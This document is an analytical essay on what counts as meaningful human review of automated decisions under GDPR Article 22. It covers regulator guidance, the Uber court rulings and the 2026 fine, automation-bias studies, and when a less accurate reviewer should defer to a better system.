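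The Dutch regulator concedes that judging an algorithm's output can be harder than making the decision unaided, and that a specialist may not be able to master both their own field and the algorithm. It suggests a team in which the people who decide about individuals work with colleagues who understand the algorithm. This is a sensible response to complex systems, but the competence may then be spread over several people, none of whom alone could change the decision on good grounds.

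### Time and records

No regulator sets a minimum review time. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains that the right amount depends on the decision, and asks how many cases a reviewer handles in a day and whether she has a target to meet. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review. A bank could meet the time criterion by trying out the review before it introduces the system, as the Dutch regulator advises. It could measure how long employees need to read a file and contact an applicant when something is missing, and hire accordingly.

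Both regulators use social media moderators as their example of reviewers with too little time. An algorithm flags a post, and a worker, often badly paid and without legal training, has a few seconds to decide whether it should stay up. The time reviewers have also depends on what their employer rewards. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that management's targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and that many employees processed them without a proper review.

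The ICO also wants a record of the part a person played in each decision. A name, a time and a click on "confirm" don't show whether the employee considered the case, but a log would be enough if it also showed which documents she opened, what she thought of the applicant's explanation and why she accepted the recommendation. The EDPS lists decision logs, a record of every override, and regular sampling of both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, with 10 per cent as an example rate.

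Keeping records can discourage reviewers from using their authority to disagree, as the Polish advisers found. If managers ask about logged departures from the system's recommendation, an employee who agrees with everything never has to explain herself, so agreeing is easier. It would be fairer to ask reviewers to explain agreement as well as disagreement, at least in some cases, although that takes more of their time.

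### What the UK regulator found among employers

The ICO has applied its view of meaningful involvement to recruitment. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports, and published its findings on the same day as the draft guidance. *Meaningful human involvement*, the part of the findings on human review, reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions. The tools scored candidates on their applications and tests, and hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand for the next stage. The evidence still suggested to the ICO that many of the decisions were solely automated.

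Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks to reject each one.

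This manager had the data and the authority to advance a red candidate, and she acted before the rejection went out, but she made no real use of the data or that authority. In the contrasting example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, has other material such as CVs, and makes a final decision on each person. That is meaningful involvement, but it requires much of the labour that the tool was supposed to save. The ICO acknowledges that these tools exist to reduce human labour, and says employers can either involve a person properly in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decision is automated and provide the legal safeguards.

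The finding does not depend on whether the tool was any good. Even if nearly all the candidates rated red would have made poor employees, the manager who glanced at them took no meaningful part in rejecting them. The problem is not limited to recruiters. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the guidance, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

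### Objections in the Dutch consultation

*Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, May 2025) is the Dutch regulator's anonymous summary of responses to its consultation from government bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics. Several respondents asked what legal status the consultation document had. Others wanted the regulator to explain when something is a "decision".

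The most far-reaching objection came from respondents who held that meaningful intervention is impossible when an algorithm uses data and methods that cannot be explained in an understandable way, as with machine learning that looks for complex patterns. If they are right, no amount of training or time would help the reviewer, and a controller with such a system could never take its decisions out of Article 22. The regulator had been more optimistic in its draft, accepting that machine learning makes transparency harder but pointing to techniques under development that might give enough insight.

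The objection is strongest if the reviewer has to follow the system's reasoning. It is weaker for the warehouse manager, who could correct the algorithm without knowing how it weighed lateness. She needed to know only that it had no access to the calendar.

Some respondents also thought people should be involved earlier, and that the algorithm should not hand the reviewer a final decision. The regulator's draft had gone some way towards this. It says that if a person checks only a finished output without knowing how the algorithm produced it, the algorithm has in effect already decided, but that a thorough analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful. An algorithm that summarises an applicant's payment history leaves the employee more to do than one that recommends refusal, though a summary can also steer her by leaving things out.

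Respondents also feared that organisations would hold individual reviewers responsible for errors caused by wider choices, and that the reviewers' presence would lend the system legitimacy while making it harder to hold anyone to account. One suggestion was that large organisations should appoint a senior person to answer for the whole process. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that published its submission, was more inclined to add requirements than to doubt them. It wrote that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable".

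### Can a weaker reviewer meet the criteria?

In the earlier bank example, the employee may know that the system predicts repayment better than she does. She can still have the authority to change a refusal, and she can look at the case before the decision goes out. Neither criterion depends on her reaching a better answer than the system. Record-keeping doesn't either, since she can write down what she examined and why she accepted the recommendation.

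Understanding the system doesn't require the reviewer to outperform it, and may even give her a reason to defer. If she knows that it errs less often than she does, she can infer that when they disagree, she is probably the one who is wrong. Knowledge of the field requires only that she be able to make the decision herself, even if she would do it less well than the system.

Regulators who require the reviewer to consider relevant data assume that she will sometimes have information the system lacks. That is a modest assumption, since an employee who would do worse than the system over a thousand applications may still be right about the one with the misplaced comma. But it becomes less safe as organisations give their systems more information. For example, an employer could easily connect the warehouse algorithm to the calendar.

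Time is harder to classify. A reviewer needs enough of it to find any problems, so judging how much is enough requires some idea of what a longer review would achieve. Even if an extra ten minutes never makes an employee's answer more accurate, it can still show that she took the applicant seriously.

To find errors, a reviewer needs a better answer than the AI's, at least in the cases where she intervenes. She has to recognise that a particular output is wrong and be right about that more often than not.

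The EDPS builds this assumption into its 2025 report, which defines meaningful human oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Quality here includes fairness and accountability as well as accuracy. But if the only question is whether the applicant will repay, and the employee's changes make the predictions worse on balance, her involvement is not meaningful in this sense, however carefully she reads the file. The same review could well meet the ICO's criteria.

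None of the regulators gives a rule for a system that is reliably better than its reviewer. The EDPS comes closest when it quotes *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator can judge only in a general way whether the results are acceptable, and has "been given an impossible task". The EDPS responds with clearer interfaces, more time and less mental strain. These would help a tired or overloaded operator, but not an alert one who is less accurate than the machine.

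The EDPS also warns of automation bias, in which an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, so that the decision becomes automated in effect. The warning fits less well when an operator accepts the output because she has seen evidence that the system outperforms her, but the EDPS does not distinguish the two cases.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also recognises that people sometimes distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate, which it calls algorithmic aversion. It accepts that human bias can be a reason to prefer an algorithm, yet it advises that training should not present the algorithm as infallible or as better than humans. When a system has proved better than humans, this advice is hard to reconcile with the regulator's view that reviewers should know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, because they would learn its error rate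 without learning how it compares with their own.

The EDPS's 2026 checklist raises the conflict most directly, in an item on disagreements between a person and a system that reports high confidence in its output. It calls for a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, referral to senior management. The EDPS does not indicate whose judgement should prevail, and a senior manager may be no better than the reviewer at predicting who will repay a loan.

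## Rubber-stamping: how an empty review is recognised

A rubber stamp is a review that approves a system's output without any examination that could have changed it. Suppose a bank employee confirms a system's refusal of a loan. If she would also have confirmed it had the file contained another customer's debts by mistake, her review was a rubber stamp, even if this particular refusal was correct. The number of times a reviewer has agreed with the system does not settle whether her reviews are real, because a reviewer who would catch such a mistake may never have had to stop a refusal.

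A review can be empty because the employee has no power to change the outcome, however carefully she reads. It can also be empty because she has that power but does nothing to find out when to use it, like the hiring manager in the ICO's case study who glanced at the candidates marked red. Meeting the regulators' criteria makes an empty review less likely, but an employee with authority, training and plenty of time can still click through the files without examining them.

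Under the definition, a review can be empty for some errors and real for others. An employee may be sure to notice an income with three extra zeros and still miss, every time, that an applicant repaid a debt last month. A court applying Article 22, however, has to decide whether or not the decision rested solely on automated processing.

### Three employees with the same log

Suppose Ines, Tom and Ruth each review 100 refusals that the bank's system has recommended, and each confirms all 100.

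Ines doesn't open the files. Tom opens every one and checks that the data belong to the applicant, that the figures are plausible and that the system had everything the applicant told the bank. He finds nothing wrong. He would have lent to perhaps a dozen of these people, but he has seen the bank's tests and knows that the system is usually right about repayment when he disagrees with it, so he lets the refusals stand. Ruth opens her files too. One contains an employer's letter showing that the applicant earns twice the salary the system recorded. Ruth reads it, assumes the system took it into account, and confirms the refusal.

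Ines's review is a rubber stamp. Tom's is warranted deference, which means accepting an output because there is good reason to think it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement. Ruth shows automation bias because she trusted the system over the evidence in front of her. The bank's log contains 300 identical entries.

These labels can overlap, because "rubber stamp" describes what a review could have achieved, while the other two describe why a person accepts an output. Ines may have skipped the files because she had seen the same tests as Tom. Her trust in the predictions could be well founded, but her review would still be a rubber stamp, because she would have let another customer's debts through.

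A longer log helps only a little, and it helps less as the system improves. Suppose one recommended refusal in 100 contains a mistake that a careful reader of the file would spot, and Tom spots every one. A batch of 100 would contain no such mistake about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and Tom's log would then look exactly like Ines's. If only one refusal in 1,000 contains a visible mistake, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Telling the two employees apart therefore requires evidence of something other than agreement.

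### What Uber could not show about its risk team

The Amsterdam courts had to judge whether human review was empty in a case about Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber's software compared drivers' activity with dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. According to Uber, its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand and deactivated a driver's account only if two members agreed. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. Four drivers who had lost their accounts argued that the decisions were solely automated.

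In March 2021, the court of first instance ruled against them on this point. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the court found that deactivation did not happen without human intervention because two employees took the final decision. The ruling did not depend on what those employees had looked at.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had breached Article 22 towards three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions. The judges also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or otherwise let them put their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases that employees had decided on the basis of a conversation with the driver after a first warning and a temporary block. Uber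 had therefore not shown that the employees' work was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

The court found only that Uber, which had all the records, had not shown that its employees in Kraków did more than click through the files. A company whose staff review cases carefully but keep no record of it would lose in the same way. That seems fair, since a driver can't prove what happened in an office in another country.

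The missing figures would have been good evidence of whether the review could change anything. If Uber had shown, say, that the team spoke to 500 blocked drivers in a year and restored 60 of their accounts, the court would have known that a driver's answer could make a difference. The protocols showed only what the employees were supposed to do.

The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed, and the judges thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. But the interview shows only that an employee listened to the driver, or at least was present, not that anything the driver said could have saved the account. If Uber had interviewed every driver from a script and then deactivated all of them, the interviews would have been no more meaningful as review than the clicks.

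The Court of Appeal also held that the right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision applies only to solely automated decisions, so the three drivers were entitled to one and the fourth was not. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, arguing that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person finally takes. He prefers the view of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a driver faces much the same problem as the Austrian claimants who ask about credit scores, because he has to show that the review was empty before he can get the information that might help him show it.

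Uber argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold the information. The court ruled that they did not justify withholding all of it. By October 2023, Uber had still not complied, and the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The fine of August 2026

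The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later examined other deactivations at Uber and found that no person had taken part in them. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, had complained to France's regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 French drivers. The Dutch regulator handled the complaint because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later.

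EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary of the decision, describes how Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The systems temporarily deactivated an account when they flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. According to the summary, Uber has since ended the violations.

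Uber rejects both the findings and the size of the fine. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes a spokesperson who said that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare, were usually brief, and that it never closed these accounts permanently without a human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

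That figure matters more for the size of the fine than for the breach, because Article 22 protects each driver individually. It covers only one of about five years and leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the regulator has not published its own total, and puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

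Uber has appealed. The EDPB's summary of 8 October 2026 records that there was no final judicial decision, and a 4 November note by the law firm Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), reports no development after the appeal.

The fine gives little guidance on how good a review has to be. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", so there was apparently no review for the regulator to assess. The law firm Hunton writes less precisely that Uber made the decisions "without meaningful human involvement", which might suggest that the regulator had examined a review and found it inadequate. Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. Ruth and Tom both looked at their files, and Ines could claim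 to have looked at a screen, so Verdier's remark does not settle whether their reviews were good enough.

The fine and the 2023 judgment also seem to concern different decisions. According to the CNIL, the fraud cases that led to the fine were temporary deactivations, whereas the drivers in the Amsterdam case had permanently lost their accounts after the Kraków team had supposedly investigated. But if Uber persuades the judges on appeal that employees did review the permanent deactivations for low ratings, the judges will have to ask what those employees did, as the Court of Appeal did in 2023.

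### How rarely Polish advisers changed the result

People often cite low override rates as proof of rubber-stamping. In Poland, advisers could override the category that an algorithm assigned to each unemployed person, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

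The figure alone is compatible with careful reviews, since conscientious advisers would have changed few results if the algorithm put nearly everyone in the right category. But the algorithm's accuracy was hard to check. A loan is eventually repaid or defaulted on, whereas no later event reveals which category was right for a person. The figure also leaves out any case where an adviser got a different category by rewording a job-seeker's answer before the algorithm calculated the result.

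The pressure on some advisers not to make changes is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 0.58 per cent figure. Those advisers would have hesitated to change a category even when they could see it was wrong. The same figure would have meant something quite different if every adviser had been free to disagree and had half an hour for each job-seeker.

A higher override rate than the Polish figure does not necessarily mean that an organisation reviews its decisions better. An organisation with a bad system and mediocre reviewers could easily have an override rate of 10 per cent, and one with an excellent system and excellent reviewers a rate below 1 per cent.

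### Experiments on automation bias

An office's records seldom show which approvals were mistaken. Researchers can identify mistaken approvals in an experiment, because they know the right answers and can make the system give a wrong one.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task, watching a set of gauges and responding to certain events. Some students also had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

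An omission error occurs when a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong recommendation. Students using the aid did so in about 65 per cent of the cases where it recommended a wrong action, although their gauges contradicted it.

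Ruth made a commission error when she confirmed a refusal that the employer's letter contradicted. An omission error would occur if nobody examined a fraudulent application because the system raised no alarm. Reviews that cover only recommended refusals, as the bank's do, can't catch such errors.

The 1999 result is clear partly because the situation was simple. The students knew the gauges were infallible, so they had no warrant to defer to the aid when it contradicted the gauges. Few reviewers have a source that reliable. A loan officer has a file and her experience, and both can mislead her.

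*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. Half of the doctors were given only correct recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

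Doctors given correct recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average and those given flawed ones 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations and their training had warned them about errors, but this was not enough to protect them.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Every doctor had access to recommendations, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial can't show how the doctors would have scored with no chatbot. Half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong, which is also far more than the doctors had reason to expect. Someone who believes an adviser is right nine times out of ten will sensibly follow it in some cases despite her doubts, and she will look biased if it has secretly been made wrong half the time. Part of what the trial measured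 may therefore have been reasonable trust rather than bias. To separate the two, an experiment would have to tell participants how often the system errs and then make it err that often.

### Four signs of an empty review

An organisation can test for empty reviews by looking at how often reviewers override the system, how long they spend on a case, what reasons they write down, and whether they notice planted errors. Ines can pass each of these checks without examining anything. Suppose she gets 40 recommended refusals a day, of which two, on average, are mistaken.

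Ines's manager starts with the override rate and decides to question anyone who overrides fewer than one recommendation in 20. Ines responds by approving every twentieth applicant, regardless of merit. In ten working days she handles 400 files and approves 20 applicants. On average, the system had wrongly refused one of them, and the other 19 get loans they should not have had. Her figures now look better than Tom's, but her decisions are worse than when she confirmed every recommendation.

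The override rate still has some use if the bank doesn't turn it into a target. A reviewer who checks files properly should override more often when the applicant has sent new information, while Ines's overrides will be spread evenly over all kinds of file. A long run of approvals is also evidence of rubber-stamping if the bank knows roughly how many visible mistakes to expect. If one file in 100 contains a mistake that a careful reader would catch, the chance that 1,000 files contain none is about 1 in 23,000. But the bank can only learn how common such mistakes are by having somebody examine a sample of files properly.

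The manager next looks at minutes per case and expects each file to stay open for at least six. Ines opens a file, answers her email for six minutes and clicks "confirm". Her 40 files take four hours. Tom, who has done this for years, may need only two minutes for a simple file, so he will either miss the target or learn to leave files open too.

Review time is much better evidence that a review was empty than that it was real. An employee who confirms a 30-page file after four seconds has not read it, even if she says she has, but one who takes ten minutes may not have read it either. A bank could reasonably investigate reviews with very short times and ignore differences in time among the rest.

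Written reasons can also be faked. The manager requires a sentence or two for each file, and Ines pastes the same text into every record: "Income, existing debts and payment history considered; the recommendation is consistent with the file." If the manager objects to the repetition, a language model can produce 40 different paragraphs from the system's own output, each with the applicant's correct income and debts. The records would describe the cases accurately without showing whether a person had considered them.

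Reasons are more informative if they must include something that was not in the system's output, such as the content of the applicant's letter or the result of a telephone call. The Court of Appeal found something close to this lacking in Uber's defence. Ines could have a language model summarise the letter too, but a manager could check whether she had made the calls by ringing a few applicants. Written reasons do little to expose automation bias, however, because a person who trusts the system too much can explain her agreement sincerely and at length. Ruth, for example, would have written that the employer's letter had been taken into account.

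Finally, the manager plants errors, as the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends. He creates fictitious applicants whose files contain a mistake, so that no real person suffers if an employee misses one. But the test files have application numbers from a different series, and a colleague points this out to Ines. She overrides those files and confirms the rest, so she catches every planted error without reading a page.

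This weakness is easier to repair than the others. If Ines can't tell the test files from real ones and still approves every twentieth applicant, she will catch about one planted error in 20. The manager should compare the share of planted errors an employee overrides with the share of ordinary files she overrides. For Ines, both shares are 5 per cent, so her decisions don't depend on what is in the files. An employee who overrides 70 per cent of the planted errors and 2 per cent of the ordinary files is clearly reading them. The comparison also exposes anyone who tries to pass by overriding everything, because both shares would be 100 per cent.

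A handful of planted errors is not enough, though. An employee who catches one such error in five has about an 11 per cent chance of missing all of them in a test of ten files with planted errors, and would then look the same as an employee who reads nothing. With 30 files, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. A bank that gives each employee one test file a week would need 30 weeks to reach that number.

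The bank can't tell Ines from Ruth by planting errors either, if Ruth sees the contradiction and trusts the system anyway, because both would confirm the refusal. It could tell them apart by checking which documents each of them opened. The difference matters because supervision or a lighter workload might get an employee to open files she has been skipping, but would do little for one who reads everything and then disbelieves it.

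The choice of error matters most for an employee like Tom. Suppose the manager takes an accurate file and changes the system's estimate of default risk from 20 per cent to 60. Tom may think the estimate looks high, recall that the system is usually right when they disagree, and confirm the refusal. He would fail the test for reasonably trusting an estimate that the manager had secretly changed. If the manager instead puts a stranger's debts into the file, Tom can recognise the mistake even if he is no better than the system at predicting who will repay.

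## When a weaker reviewer should defer to a better system

If a system predicts more accurately than the person who checks it, that person usually does best to accept its output, even on files where he would have decided differently. Tom, the loan reviewer who confirms refusals he privately doubts, reasons this way. His reasoning looks sound for any single file, but if he applies it to all of them, it seems to leave him nothing to do. The argument goes as follows:

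1. A review is meaningful only if the reviewer can influence the outcome.
2. A reviewer who wants correct decisions should override the system only where his own judgement is more likely to be right.
3. If the system is reliably better than he is, and he has no way to spot its errors, there are no such cases.

So the reviewer either approves everything, in which case the bank could do without him, or overrides some outputs and makes the bank's decisions worse overall. Someone who values human review for reasons other than accuracy will reject the second step. But a bank checks credit decisions mainly to get them right, so it can't dismiss the argument that way.

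### What happens when they disagree

Suppose Tom now reviews every application, whether the system recommends a loan or a refusal, and that the right answer is to lend to people who would repay and refuse those who would not. The system gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and Tom, working alone, gives it 80 per cent. Their errors are independent, so Tom is as likely to be wrong on the files the system gets wrong as on any others.

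Out of 1,000 files, the system is right and Tom is wrong on 190 (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.20). Tom is right and the system is wrong on 40 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80). They therefore disagree on 230 files. When Tom disagrees with a recommendation and has no other clue about which of them is right, there is about an 83 per cent chance that the system is right (190 ÷ 230).

This result hardly depends on whether Tom's errors are independent of the system's. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the whole gap of 150 correct answers comes from the files on which they disagree. The more accurate of the two must therefore be right in most disputes. The system would be right in 80 per cent of them if Tom never made a mistake on the same file as the system, and in all of them if he got wrong every file that the system got wrong.

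Bishop and Trout, two philosophers who draw on the psychology of judgement, point to about half a century of research showing that, for certain kinds of prediction, people with long experience and training are often less reliable than statistical rules, many of them very simple. They conclude that experts making important judgements would often do much better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to hand their caseload to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out. Their advice conflicts directly with the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, which expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data. Their claim does not cover every kind of decision, but predicting who will repay a loan is a natural candidate, because a bank has thousands of past borrowers to learn from.

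### Authority and medical AI

Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask why anyone should obey an authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. He answers with the service conception of authority, which holds that a legitimate authority serves the people who follow it. Stephen Darwall restates its central claim, the normal justification thesis, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011). One person's authority over another is normally justified because the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by treating the first person's directives as authoritative.

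Tom's situation is close to this. He already has reasons to lend to people who will repay and refuse people who won't. He acts on those reasons correctly in 950 of 1,000 cases if he follows the system, and in 800 if he follows his own judgement.

On this account, an authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that such a "preemptive" reason combines a reason to do something with a reason not to act on one's own reasons for or against it. This means that once Tom accepts that the system estimates risk better than he does, he should not let his own estimate decide the case. If he did, he would go back to being right 80 per cent of the time.

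A preemptive reason may replace only some of a person's other reasons, though. In the encyclopedia's example, a workplace manager's instruction replaces an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. The bank's system has a good record of predicting repayment from the data it receives. That record gives Tom a reason to set aside his own view of how likely someone with these debts and this income is to repay, but not to ignore evidence that the debts belong to another customer.

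Tom may also have good grounds to follow the system without owing it obedience. Darwall argues, against Raz's normal justification thesis, that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority. An investor might make more money by copying her neighbour's trades, but the neighbour would have no right to complain if she stopped. If anyone can require Tom to follow the system, it is the bank. Raz also requires that acting correctly matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. This condition rules out deferring to a better judge about whom to marry, but it gives Tom little reason not to defer, since he has no personal claim to decide about other people's loans.

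Some philosophers of medicine argue that a diagnostic AI's reliability gives a doctor enough reason to trust its results, even if she can't understand how it links a scan to a diagnosis. Critics reply that a good reason to believe a diagnosis isn't enough to justify treatment, which also depends on what matters to the patient. Similarly, a system may estimate that an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of default, but the bank chooses the cutoff above which it refuses loans. A good record of prediction is a reason to defer to the system's estimate, but not to the bank's cutoff.

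These philosophers also disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons when she meets a better judge. Preemptionists think the better judge's verdict should replace them. On the total evidence view, she should weigh the verdict together with everything else she knows. On both views, Tom should confirm every output as long as he has only his own general impression to set against it, but the views differ on how confident he should be. If he let the system's verdict replace his own, he would be 95 per cent confident in every decision. If he also counted his own view, he would be about 99 per cent confident where he and the system agree (760 right out of 770) but only 83 per cent confident where they disagree. The total evidence view is more useful to a reviewer because he can use it to identify the files most likely to contain the system's mistakes.

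### Power that a reviewer never uses

According to the argument against Tom's review, it is meaningful only if he can influence the outcome, but "can" is ambiguous. The law may require only that he have the power to change a decision, even if he never uses it. The Working Party's guidelines set no minimum number of changes. An appeal judge who upholds every ruling in a year still has the power to overturn one. On this reading, Tom could confirm all 1,000 outputs and still have reviewed them properly.

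But this works only if something in a file could make Tom decide differently. If he has already decided to confirm whatever the system recommends, his review is a rubber stamp, even though the software would let him override the system and his manager would not object. If he would stop a refusal that was based on another customer's debts, he can recognise at least some of the system's errors, so the claim that a weaker reviewer cannot spot them is false in his case.

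Even then, the bank may not escape Article 22, because the SCHUFA ruling's reliance test depends on how strongly a lender draws on a score, whether or not that reliance is justified.

The bank could respond by telling Tom to override more often. Suppose he picks 100 of the 230 disputed files at random and follows his own view on them. He will correct about 17 errors and introduce about 83, so the bank's accuracy will fall from 95 to 88.5 per cent. He will still follow the system on 90 per cent of files, so the bank's legal position will still be uncertain.

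The bank would do better to treat these as automated decisions and rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22. Tom could still check the files for mistakes, but the bank would not use his presence to argue that the article doesn't apply.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, from facts such as a professor's age and academic field, that he is 90 per cent likely to go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would drop the prediction.

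The doctor may be much worse than the formula at predicting who goes to the cinema, but she can still correct it if she knows one decisive fact that it lacks, such as a broken leg, and what that fact means for this evening. A formula will often lack such facts because rare events seldom appear in the data it was built from. In the bank, the equivalent might be a letter showing that an applicant has just sold a house and paid off all her debts.

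Tom also has to know that the system did not have the letter. If it did, the recommendation already reflects the sale, and adjusting for the sale again would count it twice. Ruth, the reviewer who ignored an employer's letter, made the opposite mistake by assuming that the system had taken it into account. Both errors come from not knowing what data the system received, so an accurate list of its inputs would help a reviewer more here than an explanation of how it weighs them. Such a list is also much easier for a bank to provide.

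Suppose 40 of the 1,000 files are unusual in this way, and that the system is right on 60 per cent of them and Tom on 85 per cent. The system's overall accuracy is still 95 per cent, so it must be right on about 96.5 per cent of the other 960 files. Tom is right on 80 per cent of those.

If Tom decides exactly the 40 unusual files himself and accepts the system's output on the rest, he makes ten more correct decisions than the system would have made alone. This raises accuracy to 96.0 per cent and removes a fifth of the system's errors, even though Tom is much worse than the system overall.

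But he is unlikely to pick out the unusual files perfectly. Suppose he also mistakes 96 of the ordinary files, or 10 per cent, for unusual ones and decides those himself. He gets about 77 of them right, while the system would have got about 93 right. Accuracy drops to 94.4 per cent, which is lower than if the system had decided every file.

| What Tom does | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Accuracy |
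|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 50 | 95.0% |
| Decides only the 40 unusual files himself | 40 | 96.0% |
| Decides those and 96 ordinary files himself | 56 | 94.4% |
| Decides every file himself | 198 | 80.2% |

Each unusual file that Tom takes over adds 0.25 correct decisions on average (0.85 − 0.60), and each ordinary file he takes over subtracts 0.165 (0.965 − 0.80). Taking files over is therefore worthwhile only if at least about 40 per cent of them are unusual. In the example, only 40 of the 136 files he took over were unusual, or 29 per cent. If he finds all the unusual files, he can also take over about 60 ordinary ones before the bank makes more wrong decisions than if he had taken over none. If he finds only half of the unusual files, the limit is about 30.

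A reviewer can easily go wrong here because many facts feel decisive when they aren't. An applicant may have a steady job, write a thoughtful letter or come from a family the branch has known for years. These facts may matter a little, but they are far less decisive than a broken leg. Meehl advised departing from a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. If Tom finds a decisive exception in every seventh or eighth file, as he does in the example, he is probably mistaking ordinary doubts for exceptions.

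Tom will also find fewer real exceptions as the bank gives its system more information. Suppose the system learns to read applicants' letters and only 10 files in 1,000 are still unusual, while accuracy on those files stays the same. Tom can then add at most two or three correct decisions per 1,000 files, and about 16 mistaken takeovers would cancel that gain. The broken-leg example shows that a weaker reviewer can improve a better system, but the improvement may be too small to justify employing him for that purpose alone.

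### What an accuracy figure leaves out

So far, we have assumed that Tom knows how often the system is right. In practice, he has a figure someone gave him, which may not describe the files on his desk.

An average can hide large differences between applicants. In the last example, a system that was right 95 per cent of the time overall was right only 60 per cent of the time for one file in 25. Those files could just as well have belonged to people whose credit histories were short because they had recently moved from abroad. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a more radical objection to such averages in the 1940s, in a passage that Meehl quotes. He argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. This does not justify ignoring statistics, because someone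 who knows nothing else about the delinquent has no better basis for a prediction. But if Tom knows that an applicant belongs to a group for which the system does badly, he should use the figure for that group instead of the overall average.

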